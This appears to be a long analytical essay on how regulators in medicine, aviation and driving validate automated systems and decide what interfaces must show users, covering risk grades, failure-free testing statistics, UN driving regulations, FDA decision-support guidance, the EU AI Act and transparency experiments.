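ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, prescribes a procedure but lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. The manufacturer identifies each hazard and the events that could lead from it to harm, estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, reduces the risk, and monitors the device after release. To reduce risk, it must try safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then safety information and training. A manufacturer that could remove a hazard through design may not simply warn users about it. This is the closest any of these standards comes to a general ranking of validation and design over explanation.

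IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, handles software failure much as aviation does. The developer assumes the program will fail, rather than estimating how often, and grades the harm that would remain after safeguards outside the software. Those safeguards can include a hospital procedure, so a clinician's check can lower the grade.

A medical device's class determines who examines the evidence for it. American law has three classes. Makers of class II devices usually show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while for class III the FDA, the US regulator, must normally approve clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. The EU has four classes, and an independent body reviews the manufacturer's work for most devices above class I. For software, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum proposed a common scale in 2014, with IV as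 the highest category.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The sepsis tool's risk category depends on what the manufacturer claims about the doctor's independent judgement, even if the software and the patient whose sepsis it misses are the same. Sepsis is a critical condition, so if the manufacturer says that staff should use the score to decide which patients to see first, the tool "drives" care and belongs in category III. If the manufacturer says that the score is one item among many for the doctor to weigh, the tool only "informs" care and drops to category II. EU guidance translates these categories into classes IIb and IIa, while the FDA's guidance on decision support leaves some advisory software outside device regulation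 altogether.

The amount of harm depends heavily on that claim. The tool in the earlier example missed 40 patients with sepsis. If staff recognise nine out of ten of those patients in time without an alert, four suffer a dangerous delay. If staff have come to take the absence of an alert as reassurance and recognise only half, 20 do. Software tests can measure how many patients the tool misses, but finding out whether the number harmed is nearer to 4 or 20 requires a study of people using it.

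### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failure occurs, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The earlier figure of 300 cases for a 1 percent error rate comes from this formula. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

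Demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion flight hours requires three billion hours of testing. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log that many hours. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in 1993 that such tests could not establish the reliability of life-critical software.

Road deaths are more frequent, but the distances are still very large. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Only a large fleet already in service covers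 such distances, so this evidence arrives after release. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match later use and that the system stays the same, so after each software update it is unclear how many earlier miles still count.

The same arithmetic limits what engineers can claim about users. ISO 26262 suggests testing 20 drivers and accepts 20 successes as support for a C2 rating, which means that at least 90 percent of drivers could control the car. By the standard's own figures, 20 successes demonstrate only 85 percent. Demonstrating 90 percent would take 29 drivers without a failure, and a C1 rating would take 299.

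Design analysis can fill part of the gap. Suppose that a dangerous display error occurs only if two separate channels fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can test each channel for the 300,000 hours given by the formula, then calculate the joint failure rate instead of testing for it.

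The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program that different people had written from one specification. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Aviation's required levels of development work are meant to reduce such shared errors, but nobody knows by how much.

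The remaining evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA, lists what a safety case for an automated vehicle contains. The manufacturer describes the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and how it manages safety. It must then argue that all this is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. For a self-steering car, part of the argument might be that the car never steers itself on roads with worn markings. The evidence would include the error rate of the detector that identifies worn markings, the roads on which the manufacturer measured it, and what the car does when the detector is wrong.

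The quality of a safety case also depends on the people who try to find fault with it, because those who prepare it may only confirm what they already believe. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that fuel could reach a hot pipe.

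### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two closely matching texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is part of a separate agreement that includes the United States.

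Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The official notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of roughly a month.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. Each country should start a process to put some or all of the text into its national rules, or give notice that it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports in *ADS* (2026) that China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions. It also reports that the resulting standard applies to new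 vehicle types from July 2027.

The UN rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task. The car in the running example, whose driver must supervise throughout, comes under the older Regulation No. 171. The regulation's text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that such a system may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules when it changes lanes or makes similar manoeuvres, but that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". It also states that drivers may rely on the system too much, and that this risk increases with the system's quality.

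A manufacturer seeking approval under the new rules needs a safety management system, an organised way to find hazards, control changes and assign responsibility. UN News reports that this system must be audited and cover the product's whole life. The manufacturer then tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must show that its simulations are credible, because most of the dangerous situations may be simulated. All of this goes into the safety case.

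An assessor then carries out confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor can choose scenarios from the claims in the safety case and run them inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system was designed for. If the car has a collision during these tests or the manufacturer's road tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the causes before it gets approval.

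The standard for passing is mostly qualitative. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and tired drivers. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard. One method compares the system with a model driver. An earlier UN rule on motorway lane-keeping, No. 157, suggests a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Another method judges the car's behaviour directly.

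According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, also notes that the texts set no single performance threshold. The 3/n rule supports this choice, because no affordable test could demonstrate a death rate before release. However, two manufacturers may defend quite different levels of safety, and the levels accepted will depend heavily on how hard each country's assessors press them.

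After approval, manufacturers must report on how their vehicles perform, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Because deaths are rare, regulators are also considering near misses. The European Commission tested two measures based on distance and time on American records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This makes it a plausible early warning, although recognising a crash in human driving is easier than predicting how often an automated fleet will have fatal crashes.

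The reporting duties have gaps. A system that cannot continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a safe stop. A paper by SAE, an engineers' association, points out that manufacturers must report a failure to reach that condition but need not report a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way there (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

### What the UN rules require for users

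Some automated systems covered by the rules need a "fallback user", who must take over when prompted. Under the draft guidance, cars with these systems should give the user enough information throughout the drive to be able to take over, for instance through ambient lighting, symbols or a change in dashboard colour, all of which require very little reading.

Before the car hands over control, it checks whether the user is suitably engaged. Signs of engagement include contact with the steering wheel and gaze towards a relevant area, such as the windscreen or a mirror. But the eye-tracking evidence showed that people can look at something without taking it in, so Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that the user should also demonstrate an appropriate response.

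Their other proposals, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would make the handover more tolerant of error. The car would alert the user through more than one sense, step up its warnings if the user did not respond, and reduce its steering gradually. If the user was not ready when time ran out, the car would keep control and stop safely. It would also suspend films or games allowed during automated driving. The user would learn promptly that the handover had ended and why. This explanation would come after the car had dealt with the emergency, when the user has time for it.

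Manufacturers also have to test with people. The European Commission's proposed guidance calls for participants whose skills and behaviour resemble those of expected users, and says manufacturers should not test only with engineers. It encourages them to justify the number of participants statistically. However, the Commission removed references to user numbers and sample-size methods from its separate advice on testing the fallback response. This matters because a small trial can miss a large share of failures, as the test with 20 drivers shows.

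### Objections to the grades

Critics object that risk grades present judgement as measurement. The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such tables can give the smaller of two risks the higher grade. This could happen under ISO 26262 with two steering faults that are equally frequent and equally deadly. If the first matters during all driving and 9 percent of drivers would fail to control it, it is rated E4 and C2 and gets ASIL C. If the second matters during 11 percent of driving and 11 percent of drivers would fail to control it, it is rated E4 and C3 and gets ASIL D. The first fault would harm someone about seven times as often, yet it gets the lower grade.

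Defenders of risk grades can reply that a grade only has to sort hazards roughly, and that a written rating gives reviewers something to challenge. Precise probabilities would be better, but they often don't exist for new systems. This is a fair defence of using grades to plan work, but it is weaker when a manufacturer treats a grade as proof of safety, or when a hazard lies near the boundary between two grades and the manufacturer is tempted to choose the one that requires less validation. In borderline cases, reviewers can ask whether a slightly worse rating would change the required evidence, and require the stricter grade if it would.

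The UN safety cases face a similar difficulty. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching assessment method, and some assessment methods had no matching requirement. Japan has raised the problem of cars that use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. When such a car crashes, investigators may be unable to find the root cause, which the approval process depends on. An explanation of the system's internal workings would help engineers and assessors, even if the driver never saw it.

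The more serious objection is that each sector can obtain a lower risk grade by assuming that users will notice a fault. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise automated driving systems, or pass responsibility to them while the car is driving. It adds that proving a car can drive does not prove that an ordinary driver can operate it safely.

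Regulators can answer that human intervention does prevent accidents, so an analysis that ignored it would also be wrong. They can require tests of the assumption that drivers will intervene, and a safe stop in case they don't, as the new UN rules partly do. This answer is convincing when a car detects that it has reached its limits and has time to stop, but not when a supervised car fails without warning. The safeguard is then the driver's attention, and a brief test with alert volunteers is weak evidence of how attentive drivers will be in the second hour of a motorway journey.

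## What rules require an interface to show

Engineers who grade a fault often assume that a pilot, nurse or driver will notice it and respond. Whether the user does so depends partly on the interface, and regulators have rules for interfaces too. The oldest of these rules match the form of an alert to how soon the user has to act.

### Alerts in cockpits and hospitals

The American rule 14 CFR 25.1322 divides cockpit alerts into three categories. A "warning" is for conditions that need the crew's attention and response immediately, such as high ground ahead. A "caution", such as the loss of one of several hydraulic systems, needs immediate attention, but the crew can respond later. An "advisory" needs attention and may need a response later. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories can be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must also reach the crew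 through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing.

A more urgent category makes the alert harder to miss but doesn't add detail. The rule requires enough information for the crew to identify the condition and work out what to do. For high ground, a voice calling "Pull up" and the same words on the display are enough. The hydraulic failure is less urgent but comes with more to read, because the crew get a short message and then a checklist they can work through once the aircraft is under control.

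AC 25.1322-1, the FAA's guidance on meeting the rule, also covers when an aircraft should withhold an alert. The clearest case is take-off. Above a speed called V1, the crew may be unable to stop on the remaining runway, so they should normally take off even with a fault. An alert then could distract them or prompt a dangerous attempt to stop. The Airbus A320 therefore withholds most cautions from 80 knots until 1,500 feet. On some Boeing airliners, even the bell for an engine fire stays silent from about V1 until 400 feet, although a red message still appears.

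When an interface suppresses an alert, engineers rather than pilots have decided, years in advance, that no crew will need it at that moment. If the engineers are wrong, the crew may learn of the fault too late. Suppressing alerts at critical moments therefore needs its own validation, including tests of what crews do when a fault occurs without an alert.

Hospital equipment follows an international standard, IEC 60601-1-8, which bases an alarm's priority on the harm that could follow if nobody responds and how soon that harm could develop.

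| Harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

Harm is "immediate" if staff would usually have too little time to correct the problem by hand, and "prompt" if they would usually have enough. A high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and a burst of ten tones, while a medium-priority alarm has a yellow light that flashes more slowly and three tones. A breathing tube that comes loose from a ventilator would rate high. On the same table, a sepsis alert would rate high if its maker considers the harm prompt, and medium if its maker considers it delayed.

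The table leaves out how likely an alarm is to be true, which was only 14 percent in the earlier sepsis example. The cockpit rule does require designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, and to ensure that crews can understand several alerts at once. The second requirement is feasible because one manufacturer designs the alerting for the whole cockpit. A hospital buys its ventilators, pumps and monitors from different companies, each of which ranks its own alarms, and hospital records show that this can result in many alarms.

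### When American law relies on a doctor's review

An alert only has to get the user to look or act. If software recommends a treatment, the doctor may also want to check the recommendation, and in the United States the product's legal status depends partly on whether she can. Decision-support software that meets four criteria is not a medical device, so its maker does not have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, interprets the criteria in the statute. To stay outside device regulation, the software must

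1. not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or clinical guidelines;
3. support or make recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement; and
4. enable her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

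Most of the information the FDA recommends providing for independent review is about the product in general. The developer should state who the product is for, which inputs it needs, how the algorithm works and where its data came from, so that a doctor can judge whether the patients in the data resemble her own. The developer should also provide the results of clinical studies and identify any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. All of this can go in the labelling, which the doctor can read when she isn't busy.

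The screen has to show information specific to the patient, including any missing or unexpected input. In the earlier dosing example, the doctor could see that the program had no recent kidney reading. The FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by showing the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, an approach called progressive disclosure.

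Software fails the independent-review criterion if its developer discloses too little, even when the doctor has plenty of time. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which details from the record it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate cases, or which variables led to the suggestion.

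Better disclosure does not help if the decision is urgent. The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that this lack of time also increases automation bias. Software that detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alarm is therefore a device, however well it explains its score. The FDA also counts such an alarm as a specific diagnostic output or directive, which the recommendation criterion does not allow. The maker must then meet the requirements for devices, which usually means giving the regulator evidence that the tool works.

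Whether the FDA enforces its device requirements can depend on timing. The agency does not intend to enforce them for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it is a device under FDA oversight. The agency makes a similar distinction between recommending care for chronic low back pain and for acute back pain after an injury.

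But 24 hours is ample time to read an explanation, so reading time alone cannot justify the difference. The more likely reason is that a high risk tonight requires action now, whereas a doctor can discuss a long-term risk at the next appointment. The number of hours also doesn't determine whether the FDA regulates a program as a device. The agency does not regulate one that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids, provided that the program also allows independent review.

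The American law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". The FDA moved the time-critical limit from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion in the 2026 revision, but Covington considers the overall approach unchanged. Cooley, another law firm, disagrees about the move, saying in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the analysis of urgency is spread across both criteria. The 24-hour example does appear under the recommendation criterion.

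A vague boundary makes planning harder for developers and gives them a reason to describe urgent tools as routine. Similarly, a sepsis tool gets a lower risk category if its maker claims it only "informs" care. Still, the FDA's basic choice seems sound for the sepsis alarm. Regulatory review takes none of the doctor's time during a shift, and the maker can still add an explanation for when she has ten minutes to read it.

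### What European aviation rules ask of AI

In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It responds to the EU AI Act and would create a general framework that other areas of aviation could adopt later.

EASA classifies an AI system by its relationship with the human user. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

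| Level | What the system does | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1 | Supports a person's information-gathering, analysis or decision | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Cooperates and oversees |
| 3 | Carries out automated operations | Limited or no intervention in real time |

Because these levels do not measure danger, EASA treats the effect on safety as a separate criterion for how much assurance a system needs, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation-training press. A level 1 program that suggests where to land after an engine failure could contribute to a crash, unlike a level 2 program that adjusts the cabin lights.

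EASA wants users, organisations and authorities to have the information they need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and the amount should be "fit for the safety and operational context". A concept paper that preceded the proposal covers explanations during a flight separately from those for developers and for investigators afterwards. It places explanations for pilots and controllers under human factors, with error management and interface style.

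Severity alone does not determine how much information people need from a program. Suppose a program suggests a diversion airport because a passenger is ill. The pilots have several minutes, so the screen could show the runway length, the weather and the distance to a hospital. If the program instead warned of another aircraft on the runway, the pilots would need a command. If that warning were false, investigators would later need the sensor data and a record of the software version to find out why it was given.

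Assurance depends more directly on risk, and EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A software tool that an aviation organisation uses in its work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The FDA's reasoning is similar, in that a real check by a person allows lighter evidence, but EASA is more explicit that the check has to be real. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

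The proposal would restrict the most dangerous uses in addition to requiring more evidence. Halldale quotes EASA as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and ruling out systems that keep learning during safety-related operation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary for drone operators, describes the limit as excluding systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right, a developer could not get such a system approved under the draft by adding a better explanation.

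The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Engineers and investigators need to be able to trace a fault, but the cockpit doesn't have to display the system's reasoning for them to do so. TCAS, for example, has a documented logic that specialists can examine, while pilots get only a command. Keeping humans as the sole decision-makers is harder when deadlines are very short, because a pilot who has five seconds to start a climb can do little more than carry out the system's decision.

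EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control, but it seems not to have appeared by early September. The copy of EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* from the end of May lists one proposal for 2026, on aerodromes, and the September conference paper mentions only NPA 2025-07. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to level 3, with comments due by 12 August, but this draft does not connect the framework to the binding rules.

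### Drivers who must watch and drivers who may look away

Different UN rules apply depending on whether the driver has to supervise the car. Regulation No. 171 covers the self-steering car in the running example, whose driver must watch the road throughout. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, where the driver may look away while the system is on but must be ready to take over.

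No. 171 requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged by checking for hands on the wheel and tracking her eyes or head to detect when she looks away from the road. Within about five seconds of her looking away, the car must give a visual prompt with a sound or vibration. If she does not respond, the warnings intensify, and the car then instructs her to take control. If she still does nothing, the car stops itself. The manufacturer must also prevent a driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings from switching the system back on until she restarts the car.

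These rules don't require the car to explain its driving. The driver sees whether the system is active and gets simple instructions, such as to put her hands on the wheel. That seems sensible when she has only a few seconds to respond, but monitoring the driver addresses only part of the problem. If the steering fails without warning just after she looks away, the prompt may come too late, because at 110 kilometres an hour the car travels about 150 metres in five seconds.

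Under No. 157, a car that reaches its limits must issue a takeover request and keep driving to give the driver time to respond. The request must become more intense within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. At 110 kilometres an hour, it covers about 300 metres in that time. It may begin at once if there is a severe fault. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens must stop when the request begins.

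The car also checks that the driver is available before she has to take over. It must detect at least two signs of availability within 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns her, and if she does not respond suitably within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

No. 157 therefore requires less of the driver and more of the manufacturer. The car must cope until the driver responds, and also if she never does, so the manufacturer needs stronger evidence that its sensors and software work. A driver under No. 171 has a less capable car but is not guaranteed ten seconds to respond, although she may know just as little about how the system works.

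Ten seconds may also be too short for some drivers, since a person who looks up from a film has to work out what is happening on the road as well as hold the wheel. The regulation sets a minimum time to respond, and simulator studies can test how well people drive after that time.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI in many sectors. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the "deployer", the organisation or professional using them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks, any technical features that help explain its output and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups of people.

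A provider can meet much of Article 13 by giving the deployer a good manual. The deployer of a sepsis score is usually the hospital, so the doctors who use the score may never read the manual.

Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help this person stay aware of automation bias. These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A more dangerous system may therefore need more human oversight, whereas the FDA treats urgency as a reason not to rely on the user's review.

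Besides oversight, the Act requires suitable accuracy and robustness under Article 15. Under Article 9, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and also provide information and training. ISO 14971 sets out a similar order.

The Act applies differently to each of the three sectors. It applies directly to medical software that an independent body must review under EU device law. That would include the sepsis tool in either class IIa or class IIb, so its maker cannot avoid the Act by claiming that the score only informs care. In December 2025, however, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the group of products that the Act covers only indirectly.

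Aircraft and cars are already in that group. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for these sectors, but the requirements do not bind manufacturers directly. Any effect on airline pilots or drivers should therefore come through the sector rules. Article 108 sets out the Commission's duty for aviation, and EASA cites it as a basis for NPA 2025-07. For cars, other articles amend the EU laws on vehicle approval.

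The high-risk duties have also been postponed. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date would normally apply to the sepsis tool, but a product sold for emergency patient triage might face the earlier one because the Act lists that use separately.

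### More disclosure, or less reliance on the user?

Severity and urgency push these rules in different directions, so the answer depends on which kind of risk increases.

| Rule | What the user gets as risk or urgency rises | Reliance on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit alerts | A more insistent message, sometimes with others withheld | High, because the crew must act |
| Medical alarms | Stronger light and sound | High, because staff must act |
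| FDA guidance | No fixed amount of explanation | Lower for urgent decisions, which bring device regulation |
| EASA's AI proposal | Explanation suited to the context | Lower where risk brings more assurance or an exclusion |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | More intense warnings | High until the car stops itself |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A takeover request, normally with at least ten seconds to respond | Lower, because the car must cope without a response |
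| EU AI Act | Instructions, and oversight measures in proportion to risk | Potentially higher, alongside accuracy and design duties |

None of these rules requires a longer explanation at the moment of use just because the possible harm is worse. When time is short, the regulators either make the message easier to notice or stop relying on the user to check the system. The AI Act comes closest to requiring longer explanations for worse harms, but oversight can be improved without adding text. For example, a clearer override button could satisfy part of Article 14.

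The approach is more questionable when a decision has serious consequences but isn't urgent. The FDA gives the example of software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. The software can stay outside device regulation if the doctor has enough time and training and can see the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and the studies that best match the patient. Disclosure then takes the place of regulatory review, even though the wrong drug could kill the patient or fail to stop the cancer.

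That exchange is safe only if doctors find the errors. The FDA says developers may in some cases need usability testing to check whether their product allows independent review, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that doctors must catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, doctors would notice none of the errors unaided, and the explanation adds 0.3 to their chance of noticing each one, as in the dosing example. They would catch 30 errors and follow 70. A developer could meet every disclosure recommendation and still not know whether doctors would follow closer to 70 errors or 7, unless it tested the software with doctors and included some wrong recommendations.

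## Laboratory experiments on transparency and workload

Since about 2014, researchers have run experiments that mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of each people accept. They have also run experiments that measure workload and situation awareness. Most of these experiments used simulated military vehicles, and few participants did such work professionally.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) is a systematic review of 17 experiments, selected from 1,714 database records, that compared more and less transparent versions of an automated system in a safety-critical field. Nine experiments were military. Cars, civil defence and civil aviation had two each, and nuclear power and robotics had one each. None came from healthcare, so the review cannot show how a doctor would respond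 to an explained sepsis score. Twelve used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were car drivers.

Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display when it contained more symbols. In the other, people supervising a robot reported more workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, mainly on its "physical demand" item. The experimenters suspected that this reflected the extra text participants had to read. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a decrease.

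The benefit depended on what people had to do with the information.

| Task | Experiments | Awareness and performance with more transparency | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | Three found better acceptance of right proposals and rejection of wrong ones, one found no effect; response times varied | No change |
| Supervise the system and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better awareness, faster responses and more goals achieved | Mostly lower, higher in one |
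| Only monitor the system | 6 | Unclear, and seldom measured | Longer looking times in one, a decrease in another |

This pattern fits Horvitz and Barry's rule that information has no value unless it could change what the user does. People who judge a proposal can accept or reject it, but people who only monitored could not act on what they learned, so even a very good display was unlikely to improve their performance. The second row is the closest match for the driver of a self-steering car, who has to supervise and intervene, although none of its five experiments involved cars.

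All 17 experiments added information in layers, usually the system's plan first, then its reasons, then its predictions. None tested Chen and colleagues' proposal to leave out the reasons in urgent situations.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five earlier experiments for the Australian defence department's research arm. Showing a system's reasoning generally improved people's performance, but in some experiments further information made it worse. Only one experiment measured situation awareness. Showing the system's reasons and predictions improved it, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

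### Small samples and missing reports

A finding of "no significant increase in workload" is weaker evidence when few people took part, and sample sizes in the 2022 review ranged from 10 to 176. The review also excluded technical reports, which can contain results not published in journals.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* by Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) describes a US Army experiment in which 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle. One group saw only the vehicle's current status, another also saw its reasoning, and a third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. Neither situation awareness nor workload differed significantly between the groups. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the abstract that the experiment shows such displays could improve soldiers' awareness.

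With about 15 students in each group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that transparency improves awareness or that it leaves workload unchanged.

### Choosing between two vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment that measured both rejection of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice. Each of 131 students completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, a program called the Recommender proposed one of two unmanned vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The better vehicle had the lower travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, weighted by their importance in that mission and adjusted for conditions such as rain along the route.

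The Recommender was right in 75 percent of missions. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. The students knew that it was only reasonably reliable, and they learned after each mission whether it had been right.

For half of the missions, a basic display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each criterion. For the other half, a fuller display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, with bar graphs of its calculated scores and symbols for the conditions it had included. If the Recommender had left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the two.

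About half of the students also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence level. The table gives the effect of the fuller display in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Effect of the fuller display | Without confidence labels | With confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting right advice | 0.70 higher | 0.57 higher |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant change | No significant change |
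| Telling right advice from wrong | 0.39 better | 0.32 better |
| Tendency to agree | 0.63 stronger | 0.45 stronger |
| Time for correct decisions | 0.42 shorter | No significant change |
| Reported workload | 0.16 lower | 0.20 lower |

The fuller display made students more accurate, but it did not help them catch the Recommender's mistakes. Suppose a student completes 100 missions, 75 with right advice and 25 with wrong advice. With the basic display, she accepts 60 right recommendations and rejects 18 wrong ones, for a score of 78. With the fuller display, she might accept 66 right ones and still reject 18 wrong ones, for a score of 84. (These scores are invented, but they follow the pattern in the table.) All six extra correct decisions come from accepting good advice. That is still better than agreeing more often regardless of whether the advice is right, which would also have meant accepting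 more wrong advice.

This matters for the earlier dosing program calculation, where nearly all of the benefit came from catching wrong doses. If the explanation doesn't help the doctor notice wrong doses but makes her 0.05 less likely to reject a right one, then with the original numbers it would prevent 0.45 units of harm per use instead of 3.0. A minute of reading adds 0.6 units, which is more than the explanation would prevent. The students' display avoided this problem because it didn't slow them down.

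The workload result is also a reason to be cautious about the null findings from smaller experiments. The fuller display lowered reported workload by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment with a few dozen people would miss an increase or decrease of this size more often than not.

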